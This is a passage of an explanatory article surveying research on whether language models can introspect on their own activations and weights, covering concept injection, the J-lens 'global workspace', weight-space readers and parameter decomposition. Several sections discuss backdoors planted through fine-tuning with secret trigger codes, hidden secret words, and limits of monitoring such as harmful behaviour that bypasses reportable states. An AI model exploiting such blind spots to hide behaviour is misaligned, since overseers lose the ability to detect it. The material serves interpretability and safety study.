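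The activations also contain enough information to recover the input text. The researchers trained a copy of Llama to reconstruct the text from the activations of all its tokens at one layer. An ordinary copy, given only the reconstructed text, again answered about 64% of the questions. A trained reader might do something similar internally, by reconstructing the target's input and then answering from its own knowledge.

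To separate the two models' knowledge, the researchers fine-tuned a target, but not the reader, on biographies of invented people with invented attributes, such as favourite foods that do not exist. Both Patchscopes and the LatentQA reader scored zero on all six attributes. When the people had ordinary names and attributes that fitted those names, the LatentQA reader named the right country 72% of the time, presumably by guessing from the name. Its accuracy fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people.

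The error was worse in the opposite arrangement, where the researchers trained the reader on invented people but not the target. A faithful reader should have found nothing about these people in the target's activations. Instead, the LatentQA reader gave the "correct" attribute about 27% of the time on average, and Patchscopes about 37%. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some of these answers may have been correct by chance. But the averages were no higher, at about 24% and 35%, when both the target and the reader had been trained on the invented people.

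The zero scores may be partly due to the activations themselves. When both models had learned the facts, a linear probe trained directly on the target's activations did about as well as the LatentQA reader, so the attributes may have been hard for any method to find. Reporting facts the target has never learned is still a failure of the reader.

This error is harder to detect when a network reads itself. Suppose the target's vector represents France, but the target has not yet retrieved the name of the capital. When asked which capital the vector represents, a copy may output "Paris" from its own weights. That is the correct capital, and the fact is also stored in the target's weights, but the output misdescribes the target's state at that moment. Comparing what the two networks have learned cannot reveal the error, because they have learned the same things.

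This objection applies less to the feature tests by Belinda Li and colleagues. A direction from an autoencoder's dictionary does not come from any particular text, so the reader has no input to recover. The score on complete activations, however, may partly reflect text recovered from the activations.

### Predicting behaviour in ordinary conversations

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether activation readers help someone predict what a model will do. They collected unexpected behaviours from real conversations, then edited the prompts to find out what had caused them. In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a short program containing the function call randomNum(10, 2). In 26 of 30 attempts, it gave the range of results as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the errors to one in 30 attempts, so the misleading names had caused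 most of them.

The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was no more than 15. The language model Claude Opus 4.8 then judged each claim from the transcript. In some runs it could also use an Activation Oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times.

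None of the three tools improved Opus's predictions for either target model. Replacing Opus with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't change this, and neither did having another model search overnight for better prompts and settings. The tools sometimes supplied useful information, but in other cases they misled the predictor about as much as they helped.

The descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. The natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the true claims. A description could state that the vector represents parameter names and number ranges without stating that the names are why the range is wrong. Activations from a single run may not contain that information, or the tools may fail to extract it. Karvonen and colleagues leave both possibilities open and note that some of the effects might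 be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

The same kinds of tools helped in earlier tests, where researchers had fine-tuned a model to hide something. A secret word stands out because nothing in the conversation explains why it is active. In the function example, the predictor could already see the cause in the prompt. Activation readers may therefore be more useful for finding something out of place than for explaining ordinary mistakes.

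Karvonen and colleagues also used their claims to test for privileged access. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge claims about their own behaviour, and also trained each model to judge the same claims about the other. Training improved the predictions, but neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it.

This result differs from that of the hint test, which used Qwen3-8B and a closely related Llama model and showed a clear advantage for the copy. The tasks may explain the difference. A copy can work out its own answer to a multiple-choice question in a single step and report it. But it might have to write out a long reply before it could predict whether an edited prompt would change that reply, and the test allowed only a yes or no.

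## Whether a running network can report its own internal states

When a copy of a network describes a recorded vector, the network it describes has stopped running. A running network has to compute any report about its activations without a recording, from the activations themselves, while it is still producing new ones. The transformer's design determines which activations it can use.

### Which layers can read which

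Information in a transformer travels up from layer to layer and, through attention, from earlier tokens to later ones, but never down. In Llama-3.1-8B, the residual stream vector after layer 20 at the word "France" can affect layers 21 to 32 at that word and at every later word. It can affect layers 1 to 20 only through the text, when the network outputs a token and receives it as its next input. One token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, whereas the vector has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each.

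Any report on the state after layer 20 therefore comes from the 12 layers above it. These layers are smaller than the whole network, and they don't need to contain the 20 layers below because they receive their output. Like every layer, they can also use packed features without unpacking them. This kind of self-report avoids the regress because one part of the network reads another, so the network doesn't have to be larger than itself.

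The same arrangement rules out a report that is both complete and up to date. Layer 32 is the last layer, so its state affects later computation only through the chosen token. Each layer that works on the report also adds another state to report, which is the problem Popper raised. Writing a 20-token sentence adds 640 layer states, so the number of unreported states grows as the network writes.

A late and partial report is still possible, because attention gives the upper layers access to information from earlier tokens, though not to the whole vector. For each token, a layer of Llama-3.1-8B stores 2,048 numbers for later tokens to use, computed from the 4,096 in the residual stream.

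### Injecting a concept

To check a report, an experimenter has to know the state it describes. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, solved this problem by creating the state. Lindsey works at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. The method starts with a model's activations on a prompt about some concept, such as bread, and subtracts its activations on neutral prompts. The difference is a vector v that represents the concept. While the model processes a different text, the experimenter adds this vector to the residual stream at one layer:

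h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the injection. The prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model and does so on some trials. It then asks whether the model detects one and, if so, what it is about.

The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time, and almost never claimed an injection when there was none. In one trial, Lindsey injected a vector for text in capital letters. Opus 4.1 immediately said it noticed what appeared to be an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. Had it written about shouting first, it could have inferred the injection from its own words. Opus also described the thought as "overly intense", which Lindsey thinks may be an embellishment with no basis in the model's state.

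The Decoder's report *Language models can perceive some of their own internal states* describes some of the failures. When the injected concept was an ocean, the model said it detected nothing unusual, then began to describe oceans as calm. Stronger injections made it ramble about the concept. After an injection of "vegetables", for instance, it said that fruits and vegetables were good for it.

Another experiment tested how the model explained its own past output. The researchers forced the word "bread" into a reply where it didn't belong, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Usually the model apologised and called it a mistake. If they had also injected the vector for "bread" beforehand, the model said it had meant the word and gave reasons for choosing it. The answer therefore depended on an earlier internal state, as introspection requires, but it was false because the researchers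 had chosen the word.

### Noticing a change without knowing what changed

Lindsey's models are not open to outside researchers. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and extended the list from 50 concepts to 821. They varied the layer and strength of the injection and counted only coherent responses. Each range in the table runs from the worst layer to the best.

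| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with an injection | 61,575 | 26,272 |
| Detected an injection | 3.6% to 53.9% | 4.3% to 31.7% |
| Named the right concept | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0.7% to 12.9% |
| Claimed an injection when there was none | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

Qwen gave no false alarms in 30 trials, but a model with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 10% would still produce none in 30 trials about one time in 20. The naming rates may be slightly too high, because the model that graded the answers had instructions to be extremely lenient.

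An injection might also make a model more likely to answer yes whatever the question. Lederman and Mahowald found little sign of this with plain questions whose answer is no. But at many layers, Qwen answered yes about as often when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about itself. They therefore looked for layers and strengths where the two rates differed. Even at one of the better settings, Qwen answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as if it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes more often when asked about an injection into itself, so part of the effect survives these controls, but a good share of the yes answers must come from the form of the question.

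The wrong guesses show how little information a model has about the concept it has detected. If it had even a rough idea of the concept, its wrong guesses should be near misses, such as "cake" or "butter" for "bread". But three out of four of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", whatever the injected concept was. When Lederman and Mahowald simply asked Qwen to name a word, it gave "apple" a probability of 97%. The other wrong guesses also tended towards common, concrete and pleasant things.

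In three further experiments they tried to change naming without changing detection, or to separate the two in time:

- They made the model say the concept word before the question, in place of "Ok". At the layers with the largest gains, this raised Qwen's correct naming from 6.1% to 23.8%, and its detection only from 22.7% to 34.1%. Without an injection, the odd word alone never led to a claim of one.
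- They stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, before the model began to answer. Detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the concept much less often, at least when the injection was in the middle or later layers.
- They counted words. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the response. Correct ones came after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and 43 words for injections at layer 35.

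Detecting an injection requires only a yes-or-no answer, which a network can compute from anything that makes its state unusual in the context. Naming the concept requires the network to match one direction among a great many to a word. A model can also say the right word without introspection, because adding the bread vector makes "bread" more likely in whatever the model writes. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that most correct names arise this way, and that the models detect that something happened but not what it was.

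Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found evidence that some information about an injected concept reaches the model's answers. They injected concepts into Qwen-32B only during an earlier part of the conversation, so the model had to rely on what attention had stored. It identified "programming" 99.7% of the time and "truth" 95.6%, but it also often gave these two answers for other concepts. The result for "love" is stronger evidence, because the model chose it on 39% of the trials where it was correct, about eight times as often as on the others. For "cats", "bread" and "death" there was little or no effect. Lederman and Mahowald accept that the stored activations carry information about the concept, but they doubt that the model recognises it, because a lingering trace of the injection could directly raise the probability of the right word.

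### The circuit behind the answer

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how the 62-layer model Gemma 3 27B arrives at its yes-or-no answer. They injected concepts at layer 37 and followed the effect through the later layers, using the transcoders that McDougall and colleagues had released for this model.

The circuit has two stages. Features called *gates*, mostly in layers 45 to 61, are active by default and push the model towards answering no. In earlier layers, starting right after the injection, hundreds of thousands of *evidence carriers* each become more active as the stream moves further in a particular direction. Many of them suppress the gates, and the model can then answer yes. Injecting granite activates carriers for geology, for example, and injecting constellations activates carriers for astronomy. Carriers for quite different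 concepts suppress the same gates.

Macar and colleagues tested this by changing the gates directly. When they reset the top gates to their values from a run without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from an injected run into a normal one, the model falsely reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. Resetting the gates had much less effect on naming. When the researchers started the reply with a statement that the model had detected a thought, the model named the right concept 57.7% of the time without the reset and 46.2% with it.

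A model can detect an injection it cannot name because the gates combine a very large number of weak signals into one answer. That answer no longer indicates which signals contributed to it. The concept is still in the residual stream, but other components in later layers have to turn it into a word.

The circuit also makes it less likely that a simple bias toward saying "yes" explains all of the detection. If detection depended on one direction that stands for "yes", adding a vector could trigger it but subtracting the same vector could not. Macar and colleagues took pairs of easily detected concepts and tried both adding and subtracting the difference between their two vectors. In 23% of the pairs, both triggered detection.

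The ability to detect injections comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before this training, Gemma reported an injection on about 42% of trials, whether or not there was one. The developers of another model, OLMo, published a version from each stage of training. The ability first appeared in OLMo after *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Training on good answers alone did not produce it.

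Some of the same training also suppresses the reports, because it teaches models to refuse certain requests. A single direction in activation space largely controls these refusals. When Macar and colleagues removed it from Gemma, detection at a low injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3%. In a separate experiment, adding one trained, constant vector to the model's activations raised detection of 100 new concepts by about 75 percentage points without any false alarms. Lederman and Mahowald saw signs of suppression in Qwen and Llama too. Even when these models answered that there was no injection, their middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times as strongly as they did without one, and the last layers reversed this. The 20% that Lindsey measured is therefore a poor estimate of what such models could report after suitable training.

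### The activations a network can put into words

An injected concept is an artificial state. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues looked for the naturally occurring states that a network can report, working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method, the *Jacobian lens* or J-lens, takes each token in the vocabulary and finds the direction that makes the model more likely to output it, now or later.

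It starts from a small change. Suppose an experimenter slightly increases one of the numbers in the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t. This changes the final vector at that token and at every later one. A *Jacobian* is a table with an entry for each pair of numbers, giving the rate at which the second changes with the first. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this table over the tokens of 1,000 prompts:

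J = average of ∂h(final layer, token t′) / ∂h(layer ℓ, token t), for all t′ from t onwards

For a single prompt, the table would mostly reflect what the model happened to be doing with a concept there. The average keeps what holds across contexts, which is the model's general readiness to say the word. To read an activation vector h, one multiplies it by J and applies the table W that the model itself uses to turn final vectors into token scores:

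scores = W · norm(Jh)

Here norm stands for the model's usual rescaling of a vector. The highest scores give a short list of words.

The J-lens is a small reader. For a model with the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, J would have 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or about 17 million, and W is already part of the model. The wide autoencoder for one layer of that model has 64 times as many weights as J. The J-lens can be this small because it covers only directions that match single tokens.

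Each token's direction is a column in a ready-made dictionary. Gurnee and colleagues define the *J-space* as all the vectors formed by adding a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. An activation vector's J-space component is the part of it that lies in this space. This component never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. It was absent from roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few it held only the next word of the output.

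### What happens when the contents change

Changing the J-space can change what the model reports, which should not happen if the J-space only mirrored decisions made elsewhere in the model. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the J-lens showed "Soccer". When they swapped the strengths of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions and left the rest of the vector unchanged, the model reported that it had thought of rugby.

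The same kind of swap changed conclusions that the model reached without writing them out. Completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires identifying the spider, which neither the prompt nor the answer mentions. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 such prompts, the swap produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals worked only at earlier layers than swapping the answers did. This suggests that the model used the animal to work out the number, and that the swap didn't work just because the direction for "spider" already contains some of the direction for "8".

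The J-lens is built from effects on the output, so we would expect some connection with what the model says. For a more demanding test, Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-space with everything outside it. They split the full vector for a concept into its J-space component, with 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder, with about 93%. They then swapped concepts using one part or the other, scaled to equal size. The new concept reached the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials with the J-space component, but on only 5% with the remainder. That 5% fell to zero when they kept the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers. So nearly all of a concept's representation in the network seems to contribute nothing to the model's ability to report it.

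They also repeated Lindsey's experiment with J-lens directions, injecting them only while the model read the question. The model answers at later tokens, so attention has to carry the concept there. When they switched off the 1% of attention heads best at passing J-space contents between tokens, the rate of correct reports fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of random heads did not reduce the rate.

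### What stays out of reach

Much of a model's processing never passes through the part it can report. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage while the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked for the language, it answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The network therefore held the language in a second form that guided its writing but did not affect its report.

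To continue a text with lines of equal length, a model must keep track of how long the lines are. While Sonnet 4.5 did this, no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not change where it broke the line. When the model was asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear. It answered 46, and the same swap changed the answer to 65. The question had brought the count into the J-space, so a correct answer can give a false picture of how the network was using the information before it was asked.

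The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token over a range of layers. The model still wrote fluently, classified text and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But its accuracy on questions that needed an unspoken intermediate step dropped to near zero when they removed the directions over the widest range of layers.

The reportable part also holds few concepts at a time. Anthropic's summary of the work, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), puts its capacity at a few dozen, depending on how closely related the concepts are. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at any moment, counting all layers together. When the words were all animals, nearly the whole list was present after the first few items, including animals the model had not yet read.

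Gurnee and colleagues think the J-lens gives an incomplete picture of what a model can report. It misses concepts that have no single token, and its empty readings in early layers might be a failure of the method. They also warn that a model could carry out a well-practised harmful behaviour without using the J-space, so neither the J-lens nor the model's own account would reveal it.

The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of human consciousness, in which information becomes conscious when a small shared store makes it available to many parts of the brain. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two leading proponents of this theory, wrote a commentary on the results. According to The Decoder's report *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable*, they called the finding a landmark and saw early signs of self-monitoring in it. They stressed that a transformer runs in only one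 direction and lacks the feedback loops that sustain the workspace in a brain. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

Other researchers have tested self-knowledge by asking models about their own behaviour, without altering the activations. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned one model to predict its own behaviour and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. According to Singh and colleagues, the first model predicted itself better than the second could, although both had the same information about its behaviour. The advantage must have come from something inside the first model, but a trial run of its own answer would have been enough to produce it.

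Plunkett and colleagues asked models for information they can't get from such a trial run. They fine-tuned models on a classification task in which each property of the input had a randomly chosen importance, then asked how much each property mattered. The models answered fairly accurately, and because the values were random, they could not have guessed them from the question or from what people usually care about. But Plunkett and colleagues point out that training may have stored the values as self-knowledge, which a model could recall without monitoring the computation in which it uses them.

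Song and colleagues reached negative results. In one study, they tested smaller models on their knowledge of language and found that the models failed to introspect about it. In another, they proposed a stricter standard for privileged access, under which a self-report should be more reliable than anything an outsider could obtain with the same amount of computation or less. A model that correctly infers from its own rambling text that someone has set it to choose words very randomly does not meet this standard, because another model could draw the same conclusion from the same text.

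These findings are compatible. Binder and Plunkett fine-tuned their models to acquire or report the knowledge being tested, while Song's negative result concerns smaller models and a different subject. Karvonen and colleagues found that models predicted their own replies no better than they predicted each other's, but they used a different task, in which a quick trial run would hardly have helped. A model's advantage over outsiders seems to depend on the subject of the questions and on how the model was trained, so a good score in one area is weak evidence for another.

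### When a report counts as introspection

Lindsey set four conditions for a model's report of its own internal state. The report must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state, and this dependence must run inside the network, not through text the model has already written. The fourth condition, *metacognitive representation*, requires the model to represent the state as its own before reporting it. The injection experiments give good evidence for the first three, at least on the trials where the model succeeds, but whether the model meets the fourth is disputed.

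Singh and colleagues, who also require privileged access, call a similar condition *second-order computation*. They compare it to programming languages in which a program can obtain a description of its own variables as well as use them. They also describe a simple rule that would pass Lindsey's test without second-order computation, by printing "my activations were altered" whenever the length of the activation vector exceeds a threshold. The report would be accurate, and the injection would cause it internally, but nothing in the system would represent the system's own state.

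Singh and colleagues first applied their conditions to experiments in which a model is given example sentences with labels and must predict the label of a new sentence. The labels come from the model's own activations, so success seems to show that the model can access them. In one such test, the activations partly reflected whether the sentence described something unethical, which the model could have learned to judge from the text. When they derived the labels from an arbitrary direction unrelated to the sentences' meaning, accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label. In another test, about conflicts between a model's knowledge and a false statement in the prompt, a simple classifier did as well as the models, even though it was given only the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome", and none of the model's later activations.

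Concept injection does not have this weakness, because the prompt is the same with and without the injection. But Singh and colleagues questioned what the model detects. Lindsey compared only injected and normal trials, so the test could not distinguish detecting that activations were altered from detecting that the state is unusual. Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with some concept and relates everything to it. This makes the state unusual without an injection. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had told injected trials from normal ones, frequently classified the new trials as injections. When they could also choose "manipulation through the text", Llama still mostly chose an injection and performed near chance, while Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also failed this version.

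There are several objections to this conclusion. An alarm that responds to both kinds of manipulation still responds to something inside the network, and Singh and colleagues grant that a genuine monitor could represent its state correctly without knowing what caused it. They also accept that Lindsey defined introspection by what it does, and that their stricter definition is only one of several in philosophy. On another view, people know their own minds by the same kind of inference they use to understand others, and a model would meet that standard more easily.

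The detection results also address an older worry that an intervention might produce a correct report without acting through the state being reported. Morris and Plunkett call this *causal bypassing*. According to Macar and colleagues, Morris and Plunkett consider the detection of injected thoughts the strongest existing test against it, because a vector for "bread" has no direct connection with the idea of having received an injection.

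Determining whether the detection is second-order requires examining the circuit. Singh and colleagues call the work on Gemma a first step towards the evidence they want. So far the gates resemble their threshold rule more than a description of the model's state, since these features stop promoting the answer "no" when enough carriers become active. Gemma 3 27B appears in both studies and its transcoders are public, so researchers could check whether the prompt about an obsession deactivates the same gates. If it does, the gates respond to unusual states in general. If they stay active, the model must reach its wrong answer through a different mechanism, and the gates may be more specific to injections than the model's answers suggest.

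## Reading the weights themselves

The original doubt was about a network's weights, which are harder to read than its activations. At one token per weight, Llama-3.1-8B would fill 8,000 context windows of a million tokens each, and one square table of weights from an attention layer would fill 17.

A larger context window would not be enough for a network to understand its own weights. An entry such as 0.0132 has an effect only through the weights before and after it in the network, and its position in the file is largely arbitrary.

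### The same function in a different order

Consider a network with two hidden neurons, whose output is

3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

Listing the second neuron first changes the weight file but not the output for any input. Doubling the weights inside the first ReLU and halving the 3 in front of it also leaves the output unchanged. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several kinds of change that preserve a network's function. Reordering neurons is the most studied. Each MLP layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 hidden neurons, and the number of ways to order them has more than 53,000 digits.

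Reordering matters most to a reader that learns from many networks. If neuron 512 detects quotation marks in one network, we can't infer what neuron 512 does in a network trained separately. Fine-tuning, however, starts from existing weights and usually leaves each neuron's role roughly the same. A model that reads copies or fine-tuned versions of itself can therefore use a neuron's position to help identify its role, which it couldn't do with an unrelated network.

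### Networks that take weights as input

Since about 2020, researchers have trained networks to predict the properties of other networks from their weights. The training examples are trained networks with a known property, such as accuracy. Early versions read the weights in the order they were stored. According to *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (2026), most designs now build in the fact that reordering the hidden neurons within a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change what the network computes.

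The simplest way is to apply the same function to every hidden neuron and average the results, since an average doesn't depend on order. Transformers take more care because every layer reads from the residual stream, so reordering the stream's dimensions means reordering many tables in the same way. Kozyra and Bronstein (2026), in *Interfaces and Modules*, wrote a program that uses a model's code to find which tables must be reordered together. They call each shared set of positions an *interface*. GPT-2 Small has 124 million weights but only 301 interfaces that allow reordering. Their weight-reading network averages what it computes from the weights into one summary per interface, then compares the summaries using attention.

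In one test, each target was a small network that stored a single picture by outputting the brightness at any given position. From the weights alone, the reader identified the handwritten digit in the picture 98% of the time. On a harder set of clothing pictures, it identified the item 85% of the time.

For a more demanding test, Kozyra and Bronstein trained 1,200 image classifiers with 100 designs, ranging from 0.11 million to 9.1 million weights. The reader had to predict each classifier's errors on 20 groups of classes, with clean, blurred and noisy images. It trained on designs with at most 2.1 million weights, then ranked classifiers whose designs had about 2.8 million or more. Its rankings were equivalent to putting two classifiers of the same design in the right order about 88% of the time.

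That reader had 3.5 million weights. A version with 73,000 weights still ordered about 86% of the pairs correctly, although every target was at least 38 times its size. On an easier test with smaller targets, the 73,000-weight reader again ordered about 86% of pairs correctly, while an older kind of reader with 1.18 billion weights ordered about 67% correctly. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

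A reader can thus be far smaller than its target if it only has to predict a score. The score may show that a classifier does badly on blurred pictures of fish, but it doesn't show how the classifier recognises fish. Anyone with the test pictures could also get this score by running the classifier on them.

These readers are also far from being able to read large language models. The largest trained targets in this study had 9.1 million weights. Kozyra and Bronstein processed targets of up to 355 million weights, but only to measure memory use. Their program does not accept rotary position embeddings, which Llama uses to keep track of word order. Training data is another obstacle, because nobody could afford to train a thousand versions of Llama from scratch. Most of the collections that Han and colleagues list contain networks with only a few layers. The collections based on larger models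 often consist of small fine-tuned changes to one model, such as 161,000 changes to an image generator, because these are much cheaper to produce.

### Describing what fine-tuning changed

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) used such changes to train language models to describe how fine-tuning had altered them. They made most of the changes with LoRA, which adds a *low-rank* table to each of the model's weight tables. A rank-one table is the product of two vectors, so a rank-one change to a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns takes 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. In a model with the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-one change to every layer takes fewer than 3 million numbers.

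The method has three steps:

1. Fine-tune thousands of copies of one model M, each on data with a known description, such as "Harry Potter". This gives the models M₁, M₂ and so on.
2. Add the same extra set of weights A, called an *adapter*, to each of them. Ask every model a question such as "What topic have you been trained on?", and train A to make the right answer more likely. The fine-tuned weights stay fixed.
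3. Add A to a fine-tuned model that was not in the training set, and ask it the same question.

If qᵢ is the question and yᵢ the correct answer for model Mᵢ, training reduces the average of

−log P(yᵢ | qᵢ, with weights Mᵢ + A)

In the first test, each change made the model mention a particular topic, but only if the prompt began with a code starting with three secret digits. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 such changes and tested it on 100 others. A language model graded the answers on a five-point scale. On Qwen3-4B, the adapter scored 4.76, while asking the model without an adapter scored 1.21. Asking 20 ordinary questions and having another model guess the topic from the answers scored only slightly higher than 1.21. This method matched the adapter only when the questioner knew the secret code and included it in all 20 questions.

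The adapter also worked when the trigger was an invisible character, which did not appear in its training data. It worked on higher-rank LoRA changes and, to some extent, on changes to all of a model's weights.

In the second test, each weight change came from fine-tuning on 100 invented news stories about the same event, and the adapter had to supply the headline, which none of the stories contained. The adapter did better than a method that had the model write a story and then summarised it, partly because those stories added details that weren't in the headline.

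However, neither adapter could do the other's job, as the scores for Qwen3-4B show:

| | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Adapter trained on news headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| No adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Goel and colleagues blame the small, uniform training sets. Training on more examples of the same kind steadily improved results on hidden topics, but this doesn't show that more varied examples would produce an adapter that works for any kind of change.

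The second failure was with the secret code. Adapters trained to report its three digits instead of the topic got none of the 100 test cases right in any of the five models. A model only has to set off its learned behaviour to produce the topic, but to produce the code it would have to work backwards from a detector to the input that the detector accepts, which Goel and colleagues suggest may be much harder. This is a serious gap for anyone looking for a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model, because they still wouldn't know when the behaviour will appear.

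It is unclear whether the adapter reads weights at all. It runs alongside the changed weights but never receives them as input, so it may be responding to the activations they produce. This could also explain the missing codes, since a detector that stays inactive without the right digits leaves little trace in the activations. But the answers still come from the changed weights, directly or indirectly, because neither the question nor the adapter contains the topic. The earlier objection that a reader might just recover the target's input text therefore doesn't apply.

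### Splitting the weights into simpler parts

*Parameter decomposition* works on the weight tables directly. It rewrites each table W as a sum of rank-one parts:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part reads along one direction, v, and writes along another, u. For example, one part might read the France direction and write the Paris direction. There can be more parts than the table has rows or columns, so the parts can work on features in superposition.

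Many different sets of parts add up to the same table, so the method needs a rule for choosing among them. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) look for a set in which each part is as simple as possible and the network needs only a few parts for any one input. They also require that removing any combination of the parts not needed for that input, completely or partially, leaves the output nearly unchanged.

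A second network estimates how necessary each part is at each token, as a number g between 0 and 1. Training multiplies each part by a number m between g and 1, so a part with g = 1 keeps its full strength and a part with g = 0 can be weakened by any amount or removed. Some values of m are random, and a search picks others to damage the output as much as possible. The training loss penalises this damage, the number of necessary parts, and parts that are necessary too often. A further term keeps the sum of the parts close to the original table.

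Without the requirement about combinations, a decomposition could include one part for each training text, made to give the right output for that text and marked as unnecessary everywhere else. It would reproduce every output without revealing anything about how the network works. The requirement rules this out because these parts would interfere with one another when several were present, so the decomposition would fail the test.

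Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, leaving out the roughly 39 million that convert between tokens and vectors. They allowed for 38,912 parts, but only about 10,000 were used, and an average of 205 were necessary at any one token. Many had a clear role. For example, in one attention layer, a part that is active on forms of "to be" works with another to detect phrases such as "it is". By changing what a single part writes, the researchers also altered the model's predictions of emoticons as they intended.

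The decomposition is still only approximate. When the researchers kept only the parts with a g above zero, the prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, about the same as the original model's loss after 12% of its training. The search for damaging combinations changed the output moderately after 20 steps, but after 320 steps the output bore almost no relation to the original. Bushnaq and colleagues want better results but doubt that complete resistance to the search is desirable, because parts that a network isn't using still produce small amounts of interference, and a long search can find combinations where it adds up.

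The size comparison gives mixed support to the containment premise. The 10,000 parts in use take between 15 and 38 million numbers, depending on which tables they belong to, and the tables have 28 million weights, so the finished list is about as large as what it describes. But the network that estimates g has about 540 million weights, going by its published dimensions, which is eight times as many as the whole target. Bushnaq and colleagues describe its design as relatively simple and expect that better ones are possible, so its current size may not be a good guide to how large it needs to be.

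*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) extended the approach to larger models by linking each part to a feature in the activations. One list of feature strengths, like a sparse autoencoder's, must both rebuild the activations and determine which parts are active. Training compares the parts' combined output with the output of the table they replace, rather than measuring their effect on the model's final answer.

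With this method they decomposed all 72 tables in the layers of GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million weights. Several of the resulting parts belonged to a circuit that earlier researchers had found by other means. The circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", because "John" has already appeared twice. Removing one pair of parts from the weights largely suppressed a step that steers the model away from the repeated name.

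In Qwen3-8B, the largest model they studied, Cao's team decomposed only one attention table, about 0.2% of the weights. To test whether the parts had a consistent meaning, they gave a language model four passages on which one part was active and a fifth on which another part was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. It succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. With parts found by Bushnaq and colleagues' method, it succeeded only 22% of the time. Cao's team ran that comparison themselves, on a single table deep inside a large model, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed all the layers of a small model together.

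Cao and colleagues also dropped two of the original requirements, that the parts add up to the weights and that the unnecessary parts can be removed in any combination. These requirements had mixed or negative effects in their tests. Without them, the parts only have to match what the table does on ordinary text, so the method scales better but loses much of the reason for studying weights. A behaviour that never occurs in the text may be missing from the list of parts. Under the original requirements, the weights behind it would at least be included in the sum, though perhaps without a label. The lists are also long. For GPT-2 small, they contain about a billion numbers, twelve times as many as the tables they describe.

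### Networks that reproduce or modify their own weights

A network can also be trained to output its own weights. The difficulty is outputting them all at once, for a reason close to the commenter's. If the last layer has 100 inputs and 1,000 outputs, that layer alone has 100,000 weights, but the network can output only 1,000 numbers at a time. In *Neural Network Quine* (2018), Oscar Chang and Hod Lipson instead trained a network to output one weight at a time, with the input specifying the weight's position.

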